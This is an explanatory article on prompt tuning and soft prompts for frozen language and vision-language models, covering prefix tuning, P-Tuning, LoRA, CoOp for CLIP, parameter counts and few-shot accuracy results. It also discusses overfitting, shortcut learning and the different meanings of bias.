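# Prompt tuning and soft prompts: adapting frozen pretrained models, and the effects on overfitting and fairness

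## What does it mean to adapt a frozen model with a learned prompt?

Prompt tuning adapts a large pretrained neural network to a particular task without changing the network's weights. A model whose weights are kept fixed in this way is called frozen. An engineer puts a short sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) in front of the model's ordinary input and trains those vectors on examples of the task. This sequence is called a soft prompt, to distinguish it from a text prompt or hard prompt, which consists of ordinary words. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) introduced the method under this name for language models at Google, in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. Other researchers have applied it to models that match images with text, such as CLIP.

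A soft prompt often has less than 0.1 percent as many parameters as the model it adapts, and deleting it restores the original model exactly. While in use, however, it changes the model's behavior, and the changes may extend beyond the intended task. Prompt tuning could therefore cause problems even though the model's weights stay the same.

### Parameters, tokens, embeddings and attention

A neural network is a very large arithmetical function, and its parameters are the numbers set during training. Most are weights, which multiply the network's inputs; the rest are offsets, which add a constant. (Engineers usually call the offsets "biases", which has nothing to do with fairness.) The language model Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026).

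A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. It first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector that represents the token's meaning, so that "sweet" lies nearer to "honey" than to "fried". A film review of 200 tokens enters the network as 200 vectors, and each layer replaces them with 200 new ones. The vectors that a model computes internally for an input are its representation of that input. The layers can also process vectors that don't correspond to any token, and soft prompts depend on this.

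Most language models today are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, designed for machine translation. Its central operation is attention, which moves information from one position in the sequence to another. At each position the layer multiplies the current vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query with the keys by taking dot products (multiply the two vectors entry by entry, add up the results) and divides each score by the square root of the key's length, $d_k$. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

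$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

In "the plot was not dull", the position of "dull" might give "not" a weight of 0.6 and itself a weight of 0.4. Its new vector would then be 0.6 times the value of "not" plus 0.4 times its own value, so later layers would receive a vector for "dull" that already contains the negation.

An extra vector at the front of the sequence supplies a key and a value like any other position. Because the attention weights must sum to one, any weight it receives reduces the total left for the other positions. This changes the results without changing the three matrices. Any prompt, whether made of words or trained vectors, acts on a frozen model in this way. The front is a natural place for the prompt because, in models that generate text from left to right, each position can draw only on itself and the positions before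 it.

Training sets a model's parameters by gradient descent. For each example, it computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. Language models generally use the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. An optimiser then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. Pretraining applies this procedure to a very large amount of general text. Freezing a parameter means leaving it out of these updates.

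### Four ways to label film reviews

A language model can label film reviews as positive or negative by predicting the next token, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. The input is the review followed by words like "The sentiment of this review is", and the label is whichever of "positive" and "negative" gets the higher probability. There are several ways to make the label correct more often.

| Method | What training changes | What to store for each task | What stays fixed |
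|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | Nothing | A string of words | All the weights |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | A complete copy of the model | Only the architecture |
| LoRA | Small matrices beside some of the weight matrices | The small matrices | The original weights |
| Soft prompt | A few input vectors | The vectors | All the weights |

Writing a text prompt involves no training. The writer describes the task and may add some labelled reviews as examples. This changes the context and the intermediate numbers that the network computes from it. Zero-shot use means giving the model no examples of the task, and few-shot use means giving it a handful, either inside a text prompt or as training data. Lester and colleagues list the drawbacks of text prompts: they take human effort, people write them badly, and the length of the input limits how many examples fit.

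Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and runs gradient descent on labelled reviews, updating every parameter, so each new task needs its own full copy of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) calculate in *LoRA* that one copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, takes up 350 gigabytes, so a hundred tasks would need 35 terabytes. Training needs even more memory than storage does. With the common optimiser Adam, every byte of trained parameters requires another byte for the gradient and two more for running statistics (Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023, *Scaling Down to Scale Up*). Reducing these storage and memory requirements is a large part of the appeal of parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), the umbrella term for methods that adapt a model by training a small number of parameters, either new ones or a subset of the existing ones.

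LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a PEFT method that rests on a guess about fine-tuning: the change that a weight matrix needs for a new task is much simpler than the matrix itself. Take a frozen matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA trains a tall thin matrix $B$ ($d$ by $r$) and a short wide one $A$ ($r$ by $k$), where $r$ is small, and for an input $x$ the layer computes

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

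In GPT-3, a square attention matrix with 12,288 rows and columns has about 151 million entries. With $r$ set to 4, $A$ and $B$ together have 98,304. $B$ starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the original model. Hu and colleagues report that the file that adapts GPT-3 to one task takes 35 megabytes, so a hundred tasks need about 354 gigabytes, nearly all of it for the single shared copy of the model. An engineer can add $BA$ to $W_0$ before deployment, so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original, and subtract it later. Whether the adapted model counts as frozen depends partly on how the word is used, because training doesn't update $W_0$, but the adapted model in effect multiplies the input by $W_0 + BA$.

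A soft prompt leaves even the effective matrices unchanged. The review's embeddings form a matrix $X$ with one row per token, and the soft prompt is a matrix $P$ with a few rows of the same width. The network receives them stacked as $[P; X]$, and gradient descent updates only $P$. In the largest version of T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, a prompt of five vectors has 20,480 numbers, about 0.0002 percent of the model. A text prompt also reaches the network as vectors, but each must be the embedding of a token in the vocabulary, while the vectors of a soft prompt can be anywhere in the embedding space, including points that match no word. Each input carries its own prompt, so one copy of the model can handle film reviews and legal questions in the same batch, which is awkward for LoRA once an engineer has merged the matrices. Hu and colleagues object that the prompt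 uses up input positions that could have held text.

Prompt tuning in the strict sense places the trained vectors only at the input layer. Two closely related methods are prefix tuning, which trains extra key and value vectors for the attention in every layer, and P-Tuning, which uses a small trained network to produce the prompt vectors. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (Li, Su and Collier, 2025) treats all three as one family within PEFT.

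### How CLIP classifies images from text

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model made of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which is a transformer, turns a caption into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the networks on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step compared every image with every text in a batch of $N$ pairs (32,768 in practice). Training raised the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors) of the $N$ true pairs and lowered that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. As a result, the vectors for a photo of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" point in directions closer to each other than to the alternatives.

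That is enough to classify images zero-shot. To sort pets, a user writes one text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and runs each through the text encoder to get a vector $w_k$. The image encoder supplies a vector $f$ for the picture. The probability of class $k$ is

$$p(k) = \frac{\exp(\cos(f, w_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(f, w_j)/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, is one more number that CLIP's training has set. It makes small differences count. If the picture has a similarity of 0.28 with the dog text and 0.24 with the cat text, and $\tau$ is 0.01 (the lowest value that the developers allowed), "dog" gets 98 percent of the probability.

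The vectors of the class texts classify the images. *Generative Models* (2026), a recent overview, describes them as static classification weights. Rewording the texts therefore produces a different classifier from the same two frozen encoders. The wording matters, in part because class names can be ambiguous. Radford and colleagues mention "crane", which could be a bird or a machine, and "boxer", which is a dog in a dataset of pets but could otherwise be an athlete. They also note that single-word captions are unusual on the internet, which is a reason to prefer a full phrase like "a photo of a". A learned prompt for CLIP can replace the words of that phrase with trained vectors.

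### Overfitting and the meanings of "bias"

Freezing the weights prevents permanent damage to the model, but it doesn't limit what a prompt can learn from its training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes overfitting as learning a rule that gives the right output on the training examples but not on new examples from the same distribution. For example, a soft prompt might be trained on sixteen film reviews, where the eight favourable ones happen to be shorter than the rest. Without any change to the weights, the prompt can learn to make the model answer "positive" to short reviews, which would score perfectly on those sixteen but do badly on new ones.

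Harm to social groups is harder to define because "bias" has many meanings. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in language processing and found that the word covered a wide range of system behaviours, often with no explanation of whom the behaviour harms or how. Studies of learned prompts use "bias", or its opposite "fairness", in at least three senses that need separate measurements.

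One is stereotyped association. A language model that has seen many sentences like "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors with men. Blodgett and colleagues cite embeddings in which names associated with African Americans are closer to unpleasant words than names associated with European Americans are. Such tests measure a model's associations, so a bad result does not establish that anyone lost a job or a loan. Of the 146 papers, 30 gave unfair allocation of resources or opportunities as a motivation, and only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it.

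A classifier may show no discernible stereotyping of a group and still make more mistakes on its members, as Geirhos and colleagues note of face recognition and minority groups. Overall accuracy can obscure this gap. If one review in ten is in a minority dialect, and a classifier gets 60 percent of those right and 96 percent of the others, its overall accuracy is 92.4 percent. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever subgroup the model handles worst. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, counts unequal performance as a form of social bias, alongside stereotyping, while *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) treats it as a separate category, "capability fairness". Under either classification, it is more important to measure stereotyping and unequal accuracy separately, because an improvement in one is not evidence of an improvement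 in the other.

The remaining sense is reliance on a misleading cue, which need not involve people. If nearly all the cows in a set of training photos stand on grass, a network can do well by detecting grass, but it will then fail on a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut and distinguish it from overfitting. An overfitted rule already fails on new photos from the same source, whereas the grass rule fails only when the backgrounds change. Worst-group accuracy is useful here too, with "cows on beaches" as the group, so a low score may reflect a problem with backgrounds rather than how the model treats people.

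## How is a soft prompt trained in a language model?

Researchers arrived at soft prompts by trying to improve text prompts. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed how much a text prompt could do without any gradient updates. They gave GPT-3 each task purely as text, often with 10 to 100 worked examples before the case to solve. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, which limited them to about 100 examples, so someone with 10,000 labelled examples would have had to leave out about 99 percent of them.

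Small changes in wording can also have large effects. In *GPT Understands, Too*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks, could name the country a place is in. When the prompt was "[X] is located in which country?" followed by a blank, BERT's first guess was right 31.4 percent of the time. Adding "In" before the blank raised this to 51.1 percent, while changing "country" to "country or state" in the first prompt lowered it to 19.8 percent.

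*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) automated the choice of words. The program adds a few placeholder tokens to a review and runs the model on labelled examples. At each placeholder it computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move the embedding to make the correct label more probable. The dot product of this gradient with a word's embedding estimates how much that word would help. The program tries the 10 or 100 most promising words in the model, keeps the best one, and repeats the process. For RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, it found the string "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which is placed between the review and the blank. With that string RoBERTa labelled 91.4 percent of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2 percent for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

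AutoPrompt uses the gradient only to choose among existing words. A soft prompt doesn't have to consist of words, so the program can use the gradient to adjust the prompt's vectors directly. Three groups published versions of this idea in early 2021. Li and Liang (2021) published *Prefix-Tuning* in January, Liu and colleagues published P-Tuning in March, and Lester and colleagues published prompt tuning in April. Lester and colleagues developed their method at the same time as Li and Liang, and they describe it as a simplification of prefix tuning. Prompt tuning is the easiest of the three to follow.

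### One step of prompt tuning

Lester and colleagues used T5, in which an encoder processes the input and a decoder generates the output. They treated every task as text generation, so the correct output $Y$ for a film review would be the word "positive" or "negative".

1. T5 looks up the embeddings of the review's $n$ tokens, which form a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $e$ columns. In the version with 11 billion parameters $e$ is 4,096.
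2. The program places the $p$ rows of the soft prompt $P$ on top. If $p$ is 100, a review of 200 tokens reaches the encoder as 300 rows, and the encoder processes the trained ones in the same way as the others.
3. The frozen model computes the probability of the correct output, $\Pr_{\theta;\theta_P}(Y \mid [P;X])$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\theta_P$ for the numbers in $P$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative logarithm of this probability.
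4. Backpropagation computes the gradient. It starts from the loss and applies the chain rule backwards through the decoder and the encoder, layer by layer, until it reaches the rows of $P$.
5. The optimiser updates $P$ and nothing else. In the simplest form of gradient descent, with learning rate $\eta$, the update is

$$P \leftarrow P - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial P}$$

Both the forward and backward passes use the frozen weights, because the prompt affects the loss through all of them. Lialin and colleagues therefore credit prompt tuning with saving storage and memory, but not with reducing the computation needed for backpropagation. They estimate that ordinary training needs 12 to 20 times as much memory as the weights themselves, so the memory saving is still large.

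The soft prompt also makes the input longer, both during training and afterwards. Each attention layer in the encoder compares every position with all positions in the input, so going from 200 positions to 300 raises the number of comparisons from 40,000 to 90,000. For short inputs, a long prompt can account for most of the computation.

### The original recipe

By default, Lester and colleagues trained a prompt of 100 vectors for 30,000 steps, with 32 examples in each batch. They used a constant learning rate of 0.3, which was 300 times the rate they used for full fine-tuning. Their optimiser was Adafactor, a relative of Adam that uses less memory. They tested the prompt on held-out examples during training and kept the version that scored best.

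A full training run of 30,000 batches of 32 processes 960,000 examples, counting repeats, which is far more than most of their datasets contained. They trained on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks, the smallest of which has only 250 training examples. A full run would go through that set 3,840 times, so it matters that they selected the prompt on held-out data. For the largest T5, a 100-vector prompt for a task with about 9,400 yes/no questions converged in just under four hours on 16 Google TPU v3 chips.

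The method also has a preliminary stage that does change the model's weights. Google had pretrained T5 to restore missing stretches of text, with special markers showing where the gaps were. Every input had contained these markers, and every correct output had begun with one. Lester and colleagues suspected that this pattern would be hard to override with a prompt alone. They therefore trained T5 to continue ordinary text for up to 100,000 further steps, about 10 percent of the length of its original pretraining, and then froze it. This is done only once, since every later prompt can use the same adapted model. Without this stage, three of the five model sizes never learned to produce a valid label on many tasks, though the largest model did well either way.

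The choice of model still matters when the weights are frozen, because prompt tuning can only use behaviour that a change of input can bring out. T5 needed extra pretraining before prompt tuning worked reliably at most model sizes.

### Initialization and length

Gradient descent needs starting values for $P$, and Lester and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them:

- **Random numbers.** They drew every entry uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5.
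- **Vocabulary.** They copied the embeddings of tokens sampled from the 5,000 most common ones.
- **Class labels.** They copied the embeddings of the possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative", averaging the embeddings where a label had several tokens. Since there are usually fewer labels than vectors, they filled the remaining rows with sampled vocabulary.

Starting the soft prompt from class labels worked best and starting it from random numbers worked worst, although the differences disappeared in the largest model. The idea behind using labels is that the model has to output those words, so a prompt that starts with them should steer it towards valid answers.

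Li and Liang found something similar for prefix tuning with few training examples. Random starting values gave poor and erratic results, while starting from the model's own internal vectors for real words helped considerably. Words related to the task, such as "summarization", did slightly better than unrelated ones, such as "elephant", but even "elephant" did better than random values. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from starting in a region the model already handles well, and the meaning of the words adds only a little.

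A soft prompt can also be initialized from another trained prompt. The survey by Li and colleagues describes SPoT, a method that first trains prompts on tasks with plenty of data. One version trains a single general prompt and uses it as the starting point for every new task. The other version briefly trains a prompt on the new task, compares it with prompts from earlier tasks at the same early stage of training, and starts again from the finished prompt of the most similar task. Starting from a trained prompt can improve results, but it requires training the source prompts first, and the new task's parameter count doesn't include that extra computation.

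The best prompt length depends on the model and the task. Lester and colleagues tried 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors. Most model sizes needed more than one vector to perform well, but the 11-billion-parameter model did well with just one. Using more than 20 brought only small gains, and using more than 100 slightly hurt the larger models' performance. For prefix tuning, Li and Liang found that performance peaked at about 10 positions for describing tables in words and about 200 for summarizing news articles. Longer prefixes fitted the training data better but did slightly worse on the test data, which Li and Liang interpreted as a sign of overfitting.

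### Prefix tuning

Li and Liang started from the observation that context can steer a model without changing its weights. For example, putting "Barack" in the context makes "Obama" a much more probable next word. They looked for a context that would steer the model on a whole task, and they allowed it to consist of trained numbers in every layer.

In prompt tuning, the trained vectors enter only at the bottom, and the model computes everything above them. In T5's encoder each position can draw on all the others, so the vectors at the prompt positions change with the review as they pass through the layers. Prefix tuning instead supplies the key and value at each prefix position in every layer, and these remain the same for every input. Li and Liang write $h_i$ for all the keys and values at position $i$, across all layers, and $z_i$ for the token there:

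$$h_i = \begin{cases} P_\theta[i,:] & \text{if } i \text{ is in the prefix} \\ \text{LM}_\phi(z_i, h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the first line, the numbers come from a trained matrix. The second line is the frozen model's ordinary computation, which depends on the prefix because the earlier positions $h_{<i}$ include it.

Li and Liang also trained a version with vectors only at the input layer, much like prompt tuning, and it performed clearly worse in OpenAI's earlier GPT-2 model. Placing the trained vectors between the input and the output worked slightly worse than placing them at the front. Their explanation is that vectors in the middle can affect how the model writes the output, but not how it processes the input.

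Training the matrix $P_\theta$ directly turned out to be unstable, and very sensitive to the learning rate and the starting values. Li and Liang therefore used reparameterization, which means training a different set of numbers and computing the prefix from them. They trained a narrower matrix $P'_\theta$, with 512 or 800 columns depending on the task, together with a feedforward network (MLP) that expands each row to full size:

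$$P_\theta[i,:] = \text{MLP}_\theta(P'_\theta[i,:])$$

After training, they computed $P_\theta$ once, saved it, and discarded the network. They also used gentler default settings than Lester and colleagues: a prefix of 10 positions, batches of 5, a learning rate of 0.00005, and 10 passes through the data.

### P-Tuning, P-Tuning v2 and residual prompt tuning

P-Tuning places trained vectors at the input layer, spread through a template. To ask for the capital of Britain, an engineer can keep "Britain" and a few helpful words, such as "capital", and replace the rest with trained vectors. Liu and colleagues worried that vectors trained independently would get stuck near their starting values and would not work together as a sequence. They therefore generated the vectors with a bidirectional LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one position at a time in both directions, followed by a small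 feedforward network. After training, only the finished vectors are needed.

In their 2021 paper on P-Tuning, Liu and colleagues kept the language model frozen when testing factual recall. On SuperGLUE, they trained the model's weights together with the prompt, so each task needed its own copy of the model. The survey by Li and colleagues describes P-Tuning as keeping the pretrained weights frozen, which is true only of the factual recall tests.

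In *P-Tuning v2*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2021) returned to placing trained vectors in every layer while keeping the model frozen. They acknowledge that this is essentially prefix tuning, adapted from generating text to understanding it. They saw two weaknesses in placing prompts only at the input layer. The sequence length limits how many vectors fit, and vectors there affect the output only indirectly. An experiment on BERT-large, which has 24 layers, supports the second point. With the same number of trained vectors, prompts always worked better in later layers than in earlier ones, and on one task prompts in layers 17 to 24 did nearly as well as prompts in every layer.

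P-Tuning v2 also replaces the prediction of a label word with a classification head, a small new layer that turns the model's final vectors into scores for the classes. The head can label every token in a sentence, for instance to mark which words are names. It has a few thousand parameters and starts from random values, so training has to update it along with the prompt. The researchers made the reparameterization network optional because it improved results on some datasets but had no effect or made them worse on others. They found that simple classification worked best with fewer than 20 prompt vectors per layer, and token labelling with about 100.

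Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Residual Prompt Tuning*, kept the vectors at the input layer and tried to make training less delicate. They passed each vector $P_i$ through a small shared network $\phi$ and added the result to the original vector:

$$P'_i = \phi(P_i) + P_i$$

The added $P_i$ is a skip connection, so the network only has to learn a correction to $P_i$. With it, the average SuperGLUE score of a T5 model varied by less than two points for learning rates from 0.01 to 10. The skip connection appears to be essential, since a similar network without one did worse than plain prompt tuning on both T5 models tested, and an LSTM did worse still. A reparameterization network that stabilizes a prefix therefore won't necessarily help an input-layer prompt.

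| Method | Where the vectors enter | What else training updates | What remains in use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | In front of the input, at the input layer | Nothing | The vectors |
| Prefix tuning | In every layer, as keys and values | A network that produces them | The keys and values |
| P-Tuning | Within a template, at the input layer | An LSTM and a small network; on SuperGLUE also the whole model | The vectors; on SuperGLUE also the changed model |
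| P-Tuning v2 | In every layer | A classification head, and a network on some tasks | The vectors and the head |
| Residual prompt tuning | In front of the input, at the input layer | A small shared network with a skip connection | The vectors |

### Counting the parameters

An input-layer prompt has $p \times e$ parameters, where $p$ is the number of vectors and $e$ is their width. In the largest T5, 5 vectors have 20,480 parameters and the standard 100 have 409,600, which is 0.0037 percent of the model's total of about 11.1 billion. At four bytes per parameter, the 100-vector prompt takes up 1.6 megabytes, whereas Lester and colleagues report that a copy of the model takes up 42 gibibytes.

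A soft prompt makes up a larger share of a small model's parameters. T5's smallest version uses vectors of width 512, so a prompt of 100 vectors has 51,200 parameters, or 0.07 percent of the model's 77 million. From the smallest version to the largest, the width grows eightfold while the total number of parameters grows about 145-fold, which partly explains why the percentage is so low for large models.

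Placing vectors in every layer multiplies the count. With $L$ layers, and keys and values as wide as the embeddings, the number of parameters is

$$2 \times L \times p \times e$$

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. T5's two-part design complicates the sum, but Brown and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters that has the same width of 4,096 and 32 layers. A prompt of 100 vectors at its input would have 409,600 parameters, as in T5. A prefix of 100 positions would have 64 times as many, about 26.2 million, or 0.39 percent of the model. To stay under 0.1 percent, the prefix could have at most 25 positions.

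The same formula accounts for the reported figures. The GPT-2 model that Li and Liang used most has 345 million parameters, 24 layers, and keys and values of width 1,024. A prefix of 10 positions in this model has 491,520 parameters, and they report 250,000 to 500,000, depending on the dataset. The prompts in P-Tuning v2 cover a wider range, from 0.1 to 3 percent of the model's parameter count, because it uses long prompts in small models. In BERT-large, 100 positions per layer come to about 4.9 million parameters, or 1.5 percent.

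Training a soft prompt can involve many more parameters than are kept, because a reparameterization network used during training is discarded afterward. For a T5 model with 220 million parameters, Razdaibiedina and colleagues trained 462,000 parameters (0.21 percent of the model's size) and kept 77,000 (0.035 percent). The gap is wider in prefix tuning. In one GPT-2 model, each prefix position needs 49,152 numbers, and even a single matrix that produces them from 512 inputs has about 25 million entries, some 50 times the size of the finished prefix. A claim that a method trains "under 0.1 percent" of the parameters is therefore hard to judge without knowing whether the figure includes the discarded network.

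### Serving several tasks in one batch

Graphics processors are most efficient when they process many inputs at once, because the program can then load each weight matrix once and apply it to the whole batch. Full fine-tuning gives each task its own copy of the model, so inputs from different tasks cannot share a batch.

With prompt tuning, the server looks up the prompt for each request and places it before that request's embeddings. For example, a film review gets the film prompt and a legal question gets the legal prompt. The server pads the shorter inputs in the batch to a common length and masks the padding so that attention ignores it. Every layer then applies the same weights to the whole batch. Attention operates within each input separately, so the film prompt does not affect the legal question. Prefix tuning works the same way, except that the server supplies each request's stored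 keys and values in every layer. P-Tuning v2 also needs a separate classification head for each task.

Li and Liang suggested training a separate prefix for each user on only that person's data. A company could then add or remove a user by adding or deleting one small file, and still answer many users in the same batch. Some other lightweight methods also allow this batching in principle, although Li and Liang wrote in 2021 that task-specific parts between the shared layers would prevent it. With LoRA, a server can compute the shared product $W_0x$ for the whole batch and then add each request's own $BAx$, as long as $BA$ hasn't been merged into $W_0$. Soft prompts make batching simpler because the tasks differ only in their inputs, so the program that runs the model can stay the same.

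Lester and colleagues also used mixed batches to combine several prompts for one task. They trained five prompts from different starting values, ran each question with all five in one batch, and took the majority answer. On every SuperGLUE task, this did at least as well as the best single prompt. Five fully fine-tuned copies of the largest T5 would take up about 210 gibibytes, while the five prompts needed about 8 megabytes on top of the one shared model.

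## How do learned prompts work in vision-language models?

CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with texts, so a soft prompt in the text encoder can change the classification while both encoders stay frozen. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) introduced this idea as CoOp (Context Optimization) in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*. CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" with trained vectors to avoid searching for good wording by hand. On Caltech101, a set of photos of everyday objects, just adding "a" before the class name raised CLIP's accuracy by more than 5 percentage points.

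### How CoOp trains a prompt

For class $i$, CoOp gives the text encoder the sequence

$$t_i = [v_1, v_2, \ldots, v_M, c_i]$$

where $v_1$ to $v_M$ are the trained context vectors and $c_i$ is the ordinary embedding of the class name, such as "cat". All classes share the same context. The text encoder $g$ turns each sequence into a class vector, which takes the place of the vector for a handwritten text in CLIP's zero-shot formula:

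$$p(y=i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(g(t_i), f)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(g(t_j), f)/\tau)}$$

As before, $f$ is the vector for the image $x$ and $\tau$ is the temperature. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability. Its gradient passes through the similarities to the class vectors, then back through every layer of the text encoder to the context vectors. It doesn't need to pass through the image encoder, because $f$ doesn't depend on the prompt.

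Suppose the task is to sort satellite images into "river" and "highway", with $\tau$ at 0.01. An image of a river has a similarity of 0.22 with the river prompt and 0.23 with the highway prompt. Dividing by $\tau$ gives 22 and 23, so "river" gets a probability of $1/(1+e) = 0.27$ and the loss is 1.31. The derivative of the loss with respect to each similarity is the predicted probability minus the correct one, divided by $\tau$. This is about −73 for "river" and +73 for "highway", so gradient descent changes the context to raise the first similarity and lower the second. If the similarities reach 0.25 and 0.22, the probability of "river" rises to 95 percent and the loss falls to 0.05. Training can't adjust one class vector alone, because any change to the shared context also moves the other.

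By default, Zhou and colleagues used 16 context vectors and trained them with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain form of gradient descent on small batches, for up to 200 passes through the data. With four vectors, random starting values and the embeddings of "a photo of a" both led to an average accuracy of 72.65 percent. In language models, by contrast, Lester and colleagues had found that random values were the worst choice for all but the largest model.

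Each context vector has 512 numbers, so 16 of them have 8,192 parameters. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives the size of one common version of CLIP as about 150 million parameters, so the prompt is about 0.005 percent of the model's size. CoOp also has a version that trains a separate context for each class. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this takes 8.2 million parameters, or 5.5 percent of the model's size. Zhou and colleagues found that this version did better on some specialized tasks, such as recognizing textures and car models, but with fewer than eight training images per class it mostly did worse than a shared context.

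### Accuracy with 1 to 16 images per class

Zhou and colleagues tested CoOp on 11 datasets, using 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 training images per class. Sixteen per class means 160 images in total for EuroSAT, which has 10 classes, but 16,000 for ImageNet. The researchers compared CoOp with zero-shot CLIP, which used handwritten prompts, and with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors. On average, CoOp needed two images per class to beat the handwritten prompts by a clear margin, and with 16 it was about 15 points ahead.

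Those experiments used large validation sets to tune the settings, which is hard to justify when training data is supposed to be scarce. *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024) gives average accuracies, in percent, from a later comparison that used small validation sets. The image encoder is again ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

| Method | 1 image | 2 images | 4 images | 8 images | 16 images |
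|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP (no training images) | 58.9 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| CoOp | 59.6 | 63.8 | 67.2 | 71.3 | 74.1 |
| Linear probe | 36.1 | 47.0 | 56.7 | 64.7 | 70.6 |
| LP++ | 63.4 | 66.2 | 69.2 | 72.0 | 74.4 |

With one image per class, CoOp beat zero-shot CLIP by only 0.7 points, while its results had a standard deviation of about 3 points. The linear probe did far worse because it starts from scratch and doesn't use the class names. LP++, a linear classifier that also uses CLIP's vectors for the class texts, beat CoOp at every number of images per class. This suggests that much of CoOp's lead over the plain linear probe comes from the knowledge in CLIP's text encoder, which a method can use without a trained prompt.

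The averages hide large differences between datasets. The next table shows accuracies from *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP* (2025) and *MMLoP* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2026). These accuracies are for a stronger image encoder, ViT-B/16, which is a transformer that divides the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

| Dataset | Content | Zero-shot | CoOp, 1 image | CoOp, 16 images |
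|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Satellite images | 47.5 | 56.4 | 85.0 |
| DTD | Textures | 43.6 | 50.1 | 69.7 |
| Flowers102 | Flowers | 71.4 | 78.3 | 96.8 |
| FGVCAircraft | Aircraft models | 24.7 | 20.8 | 43.2 |
| StanfordCars | Car models | 65.3 | 67.5 | 82.9 |
| UCF101 | Human actions | 66.7 | 71.2 | 83.1 |
| SUN397 | Scenes | 62.6 | 67.0 | 74.9 |
| ImageNet | General objects | 66.7 | 65.7 | 71.9 |
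| OxfordPets | Cats and dogs | 89.1 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| Caltech101 | General objects | 92.9 | 92.5 | 95.8 |
| Food101 | Dishes | 86.1 | 84.3 | 84.2 |
| Average | | 65.1 | 67.6 | 80.0 |

CoOp helped most with satellite images and textures, where zero-shot CLIP was right less than half the time. With one image per class, it made CLIP worse on four of the 11 datasets (aircraft, ImageNet, Caltech101 and Food101). With 16 images per class, it was still 1.9 points below zero-shot CLIP on Food101. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's training photos, some of which have wrong labels. The linear probe also did poorly on Food101.

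*Diversity Covariance-Aware Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that CoOp's accuracy on OxfordPets peaked at 92.6 percent with four images per class and fell to 91.3 percent with 16. Zhou and colleagues similarly saw CoOp's gains slow as they added images, and suspected overfitting.

CLIP can also do better without training than it does with the handwritten prompts in these comparisons. Averaging the classifiers from many handwritten templates, such as "a bad photo of the" followed by the class name, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 58.2 to 60.4 percent. CoOp reached 63.0 percent, so averaging achieved nearly half of CoOp's gain over the single prompt without training a prompt. However, those templates required extensive tuning by hand.

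### Is it necessary to freeze CLIP?

Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on 16 images per ImageNet class. Accuracy fell to 18.3 percent, about 40 points below zero-shot CLIP. Many later papers concluded from results like this that full fine-tuning overfits when training images are scarce, and that training only a small number of parameters works better.

Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026), in *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, argue that the optimiser caused full fine-tuning's low accuracy. They updated all of CLIP's weights on the same 11 datasets, using three versions of CLIP and 1 to 16 images per class. With plain SGD, full fine-tuning had a higher average accuracy than CoOp, LoRA and other parameter-efficient methods at every number of images per class. When they used Adam, accuracy collapsed, often to far below zero-shot CLIP's.

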